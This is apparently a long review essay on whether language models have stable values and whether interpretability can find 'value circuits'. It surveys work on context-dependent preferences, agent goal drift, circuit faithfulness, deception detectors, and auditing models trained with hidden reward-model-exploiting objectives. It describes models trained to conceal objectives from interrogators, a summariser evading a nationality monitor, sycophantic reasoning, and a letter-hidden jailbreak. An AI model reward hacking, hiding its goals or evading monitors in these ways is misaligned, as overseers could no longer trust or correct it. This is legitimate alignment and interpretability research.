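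A model with fixed values could produce much of this variation. A doctor may talk about patients' safety at work and children's safety at home out of the same concern for people. Huang and colleagues themselves group "patient wellbeing" and "child safety" under harmlessness, and they say that conversations alone can't fully determine the underlying values.

A better test keeps the choice the same and changes the circumstances. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome $x$ a utility with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

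$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\bigl((m_x - m_y)/s\bigr), \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing $x$. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or placed them after long software-engineering logs.

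In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. They gave five leading models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar findings, including that models' stated preferences differ substantially from their choices.

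Khan and colleagues also re-examined the *Utility Engineering* finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

GPT-4o might have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose, or training might have taught it to give the neutral answer. In either case, a preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose may not reliably predict what the model would do. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can consistently prefer less poverty to a kayak and still have no settled preference when the options are close.

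Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same questions to five models both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair.

The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap must be noise, since five estimates of the same rate would also differ. But context can also reverse a ranking. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions in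 a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues checked for noise more directly in a separate experiment on preferences between countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, and paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 5 per cent, about what chance alone would produce. Each of the five models also favoured poorer countries more, relative to its own average, when writing a video script and richer ones more when answering a bare question. This pattern suggests that the models respond systematically to the context, though Trhlik and colleagues did not look for the mechanism. They note that the models' preferences might change with the context, or the models might only be guessing what the user expects.

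### Whether agents keep their goals

In long agentic runs, a model's own earlier actions become part of its context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not return to it.

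*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) examines conflicts between values such as convenience and security. Pressure that appealed to a safety-related value made agents increasingly violate constraints in their system prompts. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect. GPT-5 mini drifted most strongly towards safety-related values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The asymmetry suggests that each model has some priorities of its own, since pressure would presumably work equally well in both directions if the context alone determined an agent's values.

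The sceptics are right that close trade-offs shift with context and that agents can lose track of a goal. Their claim that nothing stays the same has less support, because broad rankings hold even when changes reorder the outcomes within them.

### One rule, two verdicts

Even large shifts don't rule out a fixed mechanism, because it may read the context and adjust how much each value counts. Suppose a model scores possible answers by their honesty $h$ and their appeal $a$:

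$$S = w(c)\,h + \bigl(1-w(c)\bigr)\,a$$

The weight $w(c)$ depends on the context $c$. It is 0.9 for medical advice and 0.3 for fiction.

| Answer | Honesty | Appeal | Score in medical advice | Score in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Pleasing invention | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The model tells patients the truth and makes things up for readers of fiction. A probe fitted to the medical scores will give honesty a weight of 0.9 and wrongly predict that the model prefers plain truth in a story. A probe fitted to the fiction scores will wrongly predict that the model deceives patients. Anyone comparing the two probes might conclude that the model has two sets of values, although one rule produces both behaviors.

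To decide whether a value has a circuit, we should ask whether the same components produce the relevant behavior in different contexts. The existence of some fixed rule isn't enough. A network's weights don't normally change during a conversation, so there is always a fixed function from the context to the probabilities of the next token, even if it amounts to an enormous lookup table.

A circuit search would fail if the network had separate mechanisms for honesty in medicine, fiction and tax, with nothing in common. Explaining 50 contexts would then take about 50 times as much work as explaining one, and would not help predict the model's behaviour in a fifty-first. That would make the search a poor bet, because developers can already test behaviour in the contexts they know about, and would want a circuit mainly to predict behaviour in the others.

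To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher can find a component in one context and test its effect in others. Suppose some components represent the model's estimate of an answer's honesty in medical conversations. Under the shared rule in the example, raising that estimate by one point adds 0.9 to the score in medical advice and 0.3 in fiction. If fiction had a separate mechanism, raising the estimate would add nothing there. A shared rule should therefore produce effects of the same kind across contexts, though their sizes may differ. An effect of zero would be ambiguous, because the shared rule might give honesty no weight in that context.

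Patching the weight itself would be a stronger test. If the researcher copied the activations that encode the weight of 0.9 from a medical conversation into a fictional one, the scores would become 8.5 and 2.6, and the model should switch to telling the plain truth. That switch would show that the researcher had found where the context affects the decision.

### A preference direction that works across personas

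In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the first test. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, converted its choices into a utility for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. The probe's predictions for unseen tasks had a correlation of about 0.87 with their utilities.

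The researchers then told Gemma to adopt other personas, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been about −0.15. The probe also scored harmless answers above harmful ones for the assistant but reversed this order for the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model's representations of the same conversations did not reverse the order, so the wording of the conversations alone is a less likely explanation for the reversal.

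Steering gave clearer results. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, Gemma chose a task about 5 per cent of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 95 per cent of the time when steered most strongly towards it. In open-ended conversations, steering with the same direction made the evil persona more evil but did not make the assistant measurably evil. The direction seems to represent how good something is by the current persona's standards, which in the honesty example is closer to the final score $S$ than to honesty itself.

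This is limited evidence against completely separate mechanisms. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The steering didn't work on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, and the probe failed to transfer between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have room to keep different personas' preferences more separate. If so, the result from Gemma would be a poor guide to the models that developers worry about most.

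Different mechanisms could also feed into a shared direction under different personas. To check this, a researcher would have to find the components that write to the direction under one persona, disable them, and see whether choices under another persona change too. Han and colleagues found a partial overlap between intrinsic and prompted values, which suggests that personas may share some of these components but not all.

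In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that assuming a direction keeps its meaning can mislead researchers. They fitted directions for factuality and ethics to Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions with no preceding conversation. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, scores along both directions reversed, so that false answers scored as factual.

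The researchers then included opposite-day prompts in the training data to get a more robust factuality direction. This direction still reversed during a conversation about whether the model was conscious, but only on questions related to that topic, while basic science questions stayed roughly in place along it. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

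A single direction could show these reversals if it represents what the model's current role would assert, and Lampinen and colleagues say their results are consistent with role-playing. But if a researcher labels a component "honesty" after studying short prompts, the label may be wrong by the tenth turn of a conversation. A useful circuit diagram would have to include whatever determines which role the model is playing.

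### Decisions spread over many passes

Even a mechanism that works in every context may not explain a whole decision. A circuit describes what happens in one pass through the network, which produces probabilities for the next token. Software then samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An agent may repeat this thousands of times, with the results of web searches and other tool calls arriving in between. If it hides a flaw in a business plan, the decision may have formed gradually through its notes, its choice of searches and its reading of the results, so that no single pass contains all of it.

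Small tendencies can add up over such a run. Suppose an agent makes 101 independent choices, each with a 55 per cent chance of favouring concealment, and conceals the flaw if most of them do. It will conceal the flaw about 84 per cent of the time. A researcher studying one pass would see a split of 55 to 45 and might reasonably dismiss it. In a real run the choices aren't independent, because the model's earlier output affects later choices, so an early lean may grow or the agent may correct it.

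Part of a model's goal can also be in the text it reads. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents picked up a change of goal from a record that another agent had written. A circuit might explain how the model responds to such a record, but we can't use it to predict what the record will contain.

Trhlik and colleagues let the models write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering, but they found the same broad patterns when the models had to answer immediately with a single token. At least some of the influence of context therefore occurs within a single forward pass, which makes some choices easier to study. When the models did reason first, they settled on an answer around the middle of their reasoning for a news article and in the final third for a bare question or a video script.

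A researcher could find that point in a longer run by cutting the transcript after each sentence and having the model finish it many times. If the share of completions that end in concealment jumps from 20 to 90 per cent after one sentence, the passes that produced that sentence are a good place to start patching. If the share rises by one percentage point at a time over 70 sentences, the researcher would have to show that the same components push towards concealment throughout the run.

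## Can a located circuit be trusted as the explanation?

Suppose a researcher uses patching and reports a value circuit in which an assistant's estimate of a rater's approval drives its praise for bad business plans. The circuit is small, and switching it off stops the praise. The researcher could still be wrong in several ways. Researchers discovered most of these problems on simple language tasks, where everyone at least agrees on the right answer.

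### When other components take over

Suppose attention head A adds 2.0 to the score of the word "brilliant". A backup head adds nothing while A is working, but adds 1.8 once A is removed.

| Heads removed | A adds | Backup adds | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Ablating A alone has an effect of only 0.2, so the researcher may leave A out of the diagram, although A makes the entire contribution in the intact model. The full effect of 2.0 appears only when both heads are ablated.

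This is self-repair, which Wang and colleagues observed when they knocked out the name-mover heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that whole attention layers also compensate for one another, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next word without passing through later components. They then define

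$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

In the example, that is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8. Self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was partial, and the amount for the same head varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction.

Some self-repair needs no backup head. Before a model turns its residual stream into word scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the scores. If the correct word has a score of 15 and this raises all scores by 2 per cent, the word gains 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda think this may explain about 30 per cent of self-repair. *Copy Suppression*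 (2023) describes another cause on the indirect-object task. Some heads normally lower the scores of the names that the name-movers copy, and they lower them less when the name-movers are removed.

Researchers can work around self-repair by measuring a head's direct effect, or by freezing later components while they remove the head. But both methods miss the head's effects through later components, and a head that estimates a rater's approval would probably have most of its effect that way. Such a head may be part of the circuit even if removing it changes little.

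### Several circuits for one task

A circuit can also pass every test without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates. They also looked in the network for two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once allowed fewer explanations, so a model that does many tasks might be less ambiguous.

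The same problem appears in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't self-repair, because both circuits are active in the undamaged model, whereas a backup stays mostly idle until something breaks.

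Chen and colleagues' own figures leave some room for doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, the model did no better than guessing, although nearly all of the second circuit was still there. Perhaps the few shared connections matter a great deal, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. They did find a core of three connections that got 86.7 per cent of the sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits that used none of these three connections.

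Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a smaller test on three language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the easier question of who the main character is, they preferred "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12, and in one model four neurons were enough. Across the models, the full group changed the answer in 28 such cases, and in 17 of them two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer. Yavuz calls that finding exploratory, but it suggests that moral dilemmas, where a model's preference may be slight, are more likely to have several circuits that could each explain the answer.

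Rival circuits matter when they imply different motives. Two circuits that both trace the model's praise to approval would support the same decision. But if one traces it to approval and the other to a habit of matching the user's enthusiasm, a developer can't safely act on either. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but the developer here wants to know its motive.

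### When the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test in which the indirect-object circuit had kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. They made small changes, such as cutting connections instead of heads, or ablating at every word instead of chosen ones. The scores ranged from below zero, where the circuit favoured "John", to above 100 per cent, where it favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did.

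Part of the reason is that different ablations remove different information. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it carries, including the information that a name should come next. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between them. The circuit therefore has to work out that a name should come next in the first test, but only has to choose between two names in the second.

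A circuit's score can also depend on when the results are averaged. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives a perfect score of 100 per cent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

Later work found that the circuits themselves are unstable too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts and reran an automatic circuit search. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical. Méloux et al. tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

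Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation with a regulator. He varied seven choices in the search for the indirect-object circuit, using only settings from published software, and turned each result into a standard statement of the circuit's size and most important layers. Two analyses chosen at random produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Much of that came from differences in size, but with size held fixed, they still disagreed about the layers 27.1 per cent of the time. At a given size, the circuits agreed more than random circuits did, so they contain real information. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, but that task is the field's standard example, and a value circuit would probably be harder to identify.

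### Finding a place and editing it

A located circuit may not show a developer where to intervene, and a successful intervention may not confirm the circuit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of facts in language models, supports both doubts. It examined causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt a model's input, restore some of the original activations and see which ones bring the fact back. ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting facts in a model's weights, work well on early and middle layers even when causal tracing locates the fact elsewhere. The study reports that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to where tracing had placed the fact, across several methods, models and datasets.

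Editing part of a model can change its behavior even if that part only carries information computed elsewhere. And finding where an assistant's flattery begins doesn't guarantee that an edit there will stop it. This complicates Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's search, which needs a location that researchers can both find and edit. More detailed maps of the model may help, as Braun and colleagues' emoticon edit suggests.

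### No answer sheet for motives

Researchers who dispute the indirect-object circuit can all check that "Mary" is the right answer, but they have no such way to check what an assistant wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind describe this problem for deception. They argue that the field lacks examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which researchers need to test a detector.

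One reason is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its bias, or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

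A model may also be playing a role. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it lied, but it also narrated its own posture and expression as if writing fiction. In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed, it wasn't lying when it gave a false answer.

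The same doubts apply to approval. If activations that track a rater's approval cause an assistant to give praise, the assistant might be seeking approval, or it might have a habit of agreeing with confident people. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by changing what the assistant believes, for example by telling it that the rater despises flattery. An assistant that seeks approval should then stop flattering, while one acting from habit would probably continue. A model's chain of thought can settle some cases, but a detector tested only on those might miss motives that the model doesn't put into words.

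When researchers implant a goal through training, they know what they rewarded but not what the model learned, as the maze-solving mouse showed. For example, a model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have a hidden plan or may just react to the phrase. Implanted goals can therefore show whether a search finds something related to the training, but not whether it has correctly identified a motive.

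### What would make the claim credible

Researchers usually compare a circuit with a random set of components, as Xu and colleagues did for their reward coordinates. This control is necessary but easy to pass. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

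An approval circuit needs the same kind of control. The praise should continue if the researcher copies in activations from an unrelated conversation where the rater would be equally pleased, and fade if the rater in that conversation would be displeased. Disabling the circuit should also leave the model's performance on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, roughly unchanged.

The search method needs a control as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes running the same method on networks with randomised weights. If $k$ of $B$ random networks yield an explanation that fits at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of doing so well by chance is

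$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 99 random networks and none that does as well, $\hat p$ is 0.01.

An intervention can also stop the praise by damaging the model. In the *Lion King* experiment and others like it, copying in the 12 activations typically raised the score of the new answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7, so it did more than damage the model. But copying them from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was damage. A researcher studying approval should therefore try both lowering and raising the model's estimate of approval. Lowering it should make the model name the plan's fatal flaw, and raising it should bring the praise back.

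The researcher should also be able to use the circuit to predict behaviour they haven't seen. Gao and colleagues, for example, used theirs to work out that their model would fail on long nested lists. The researcher could finalise the diagram and write down what the assistant will say about a user's poem or medical plan before running the test. Rewording the original prompts isn't enough, because Yavuz's neuron groups worked on rephrased versions of a question but had little effect on different questions. The predictions should also be more accurate than those of a colleague who has seen only the behavioural tests. Otherwise, the diagram gives the developer no reason to change a decision.

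Repeating the training would show whether it regularly produces the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning structure in four more Sokoban networks, but retraining a leading language model to check a circuit would cost far too much. Researchers could repeat only the fine-tuning or use smaller models. They should look for the same steps from approval to praise, since there is no reason for individual neurons to match. This check is necessary for anyone who claims that training on human ratings generally produces approval circuits. A developer deciding whether to release one model could skip it, because a mechanism found only in that model would still affect its users.

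## Do narrow mechanistic findings help audits?

An auditor can use a verified mechanism behind one suspect behaviour without knowing how the rest of the model works, even if values as a whole have no circuit. Suppose a researcher traces an assistant's praise for a bad business plan to its estimate of the rater's approval. That finding covers one behaviour in one model, but it gives the auditor a reason to test other situations where approval and the user's interest conflict. The developer also learns that training the assistant to criticise business plans may leave the cause in place.

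*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced several mechanisms of this size in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One problem asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The attribution graph suggested that the model worked backwards from the user's 4, dividing by 5 in anticipation of the coming multiplication, to get 0.8 as its "cosine". When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a square root that the model could compute, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

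An auditor could follow up by giving the model wrong hints on other problems that are too hard for it. But this is a behavioural test, and an auditor who already suspected the fault could run it without a graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they began with a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

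A second case gives more guidance on what to fix. A jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked the model how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to give instructions. According to the graph, it had represented "bomb" and "the user wants instructions" separately, and it connected them only after writing "To make a bomb". When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features did not make refusal the most likely response. A developer might therefore train on requests that the model has to piece together, instead of adding more examples about bombs. The researchers did not test such training, since they changed activations and did not retrain the model.

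OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports another narrow finding, that a "misaligned persona" feature controls emergent misalignment. A developer could monitor the feature during fine-tuning, as with a persona vector. But in all these cases the researchers chose a behaviour they already knew about, while an auditor often has to find the behaviour first.

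### A model trained to please its grader

Developers usually can't have people rate every answer during training, so they train a second AI system, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings. They then reward the assistant for answers the reward model rates highly. An assistant that seeks approval might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers deliberately built such an assistant and asked colleagues to work out what was wrong with it.

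The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written blog posts, academic papers and similar documents that presented these mistakes as real. This training did not make the model exploit the mistakes, so in a second stage they trained it to exploit 47 of them.

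Anthropic held the other five reward-model mistakes out of the second stage to find out what the model had learned. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to exploit these five, but the trained model did, and it also exploited new mistakes it learned about only during testing. Adding chocolate to omelettes has nothing in common with the other exploits except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model had a general objective of getting high reward-model scores.

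The held-out exploits reduce the usual doubt about what a model with an implanted goal has learned, but they are still behavioural evidence. One reader of the announcement thought the model had memorised detailed instructions and was following them much as it would follow a prompt.

At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores. The researchers trained it to stop, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures, so concealing the objective became another way to get high scores.

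### What the four teams found

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The key step was finding the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes. A team could then read the full list of mistakes in those documents or ask the model about them.

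To get that far, the teams chatted with the model and recorded its odd habits. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. When the opening words looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

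The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder, and one researcher needed only 90 minutes to find the training documents about reward-model mistakes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them responded most strongly to those documents.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished because the SAE seemed to have extracted information that the model had learned but did not reveal. They then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence as the query, it found the incriminating documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so the search could match them without access to the model's internals.

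Google DeepMind makes the same criticism in its essay on pragmatic interpretability. A small fraction of the teams' data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy semantic search. DeepMind still considers the game great work, but finds it highly unclear whether those solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

Anthropic has a better example of what SAEs add. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and uses the recipe as a search query, the search finds more recipes. But when the researchers looked at the SAE features active while the model wrote such a recipe, they found features for reward-model mistakes as well as for cooking. Turning the reward-model features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor could therefore start from an odd behaviour and find a cause that doesn't appear in the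 recipe.

That route still depends on the invented documents, which gave the model an explicit description of its own motive. One reader worried that much of the approach might not work if a model instead picked up a bad objective during reinforcement learning. A team member, replying for Anthropic, said the documents were plausibly quite important to all the auditing techniques. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of the texts it wrote revealed information about the mistakes. The team member attributed this to the training method and expected a rate near zero if the same documents had been mixed into the original training text.

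The game is also too small to rank the methods. Only one of the four teams had no data, so a difference in skill could explain part of the result, and one reader doubted that the losing team matched professional jailbreakers. Anthropic says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### A copy that keeps its secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They also trained their version more directly to resist interrogation. Claude wrote conversations to extract a confession, and they trained the model to prefer answers that concealed its objective. Confessions dropped almost to zero, even when the interrogator knew the objective.

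Two tricks also stopped working. They had revealed information about reward-model mistakes in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model. The first has the model write the user's next message, because a model trained to keep secrets as an assistant may reveal them when writing as someone else. The second has it continue a third-person account of why the assistant behaves strangely.

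The researchers then applied an SAE trained on neither this model nor the invented documents. They ranked its features by total activity at the point where the assistant starts to answer, and examined the top 20. One of these features responded when the model used needless decimal places, recommended films or told people to vote, and also responded to the documents about reward-model mistakes. This suggests that the behaviours share a representation and that a standard SAE can detect it.

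An auditor reading a list of labels could easily have dismissed this feature, because in the original Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, with some activity on text about machine learning. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which behaviours to compare it with. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

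### Tracing the hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model with the hidden objective. This may be the closest anyone has come to finding a value-specific circuit in a language model. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the invented documents but no conversations with an assistant. One feature activated almost exclusively on passages about the reward models' mistakes.

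They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as messages from a person to an assistant. The feature was active on all 100. Without that formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the invented mistakes is about poems. Five other features that seemed related to the mistakes were each active on 19 to 100 of the conversations but at most three of the plain sentences. The model was apparently representing these mistakes most of the time it acted as the assistant, whatever the conversation was about.

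To find out what the features did, the researchers traced an exploit from the held-out set. When a user asks for a poem, the model writes it and then adds a second rhyme about having written one. The graph for the first word of the extra rhyme showed this path:

1. Features for the conversation format activate the features for reward-model mistakes.
2. Those features combine with features for poetry to activate others that represent adding something to a finished text.
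3. These raise the score of an opening such as "And now".

Inhibiting the features for reward-model mistakes reduced the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

The same features affected the model's answers to a question about law schools. After listing some schools, the model used another held-out exploit in 42 per cent of 50 continuations, telling the user to call the emergency number. In 56 per cent, it urged the user to vote, as it had learned to do in training. Inhibiting the features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero, respectively. The same features thus contributed to different behaviours in different contexts, as a shared mechanism would.

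But when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the features for reward-model mistakes raised the score of "chocolate" only weakly. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients raised it more, by paths that didn't involve reward models. Lindsey and colleagues think training had built in a separate habit of suggesting chocolate, alongside the general tendency to exploit mistakes.

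This is the clearest thing tracing added to the SAE results, which had already linked chocolate to the features for reward-model mistakes. In the soup example, steering against those features changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", which on its own would suggest that they were the main cause. The graph indicates that they tipped the decision but that other paths contributed more to it. Knowing about both kinds of path would change how a developer repaired the model, because removing only those features might leave chocolate in other recipes, and only training the model to stop suggesting chocolate would probably leave the general tendency in place.

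The path from the conversation to the extra rhyme runs from the assistant's role, through a representation of what reward models score highly, to the behaviour, with no separate component for wanting a high score. The objective in this model may be nothing more than that link, much as the Sokoban network's preference for short routes lay partly in how fast its plans grew. If so, a researcher looking for a stored goal to replace would instead find the representation and a connection that makes the assistant act on it.

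The result is less secure than the diagram makes it look. The researchers typically inhibit a feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. They knew the hidden objective before they started, and their transcoder's training data included the documents that described it. They also report that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes, which still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

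### Internal tools against prompting

A team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

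With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools also worked without examining the audited model's internals. They used another AI model to write many varied inputs, ran them all on the audited model and returned the results. The agent's success rate was 58.0 per cent when the inputs were raw text for the audited model to continue, 53.2 per cent when that model had to write the user's messages, and 51.6 per cent with prefilling, where the start of the model's reply is written for it.

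The agent did worse with tools that read or change the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five:

- two kinds of steering;
- an SAE;
- a "logit lens", which shows the words that a middle layer already favours;
- an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe another model's activations.

Their average benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers further trained all the models not to confess, and the stronger version also used confessions as examples of what not to say.

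| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

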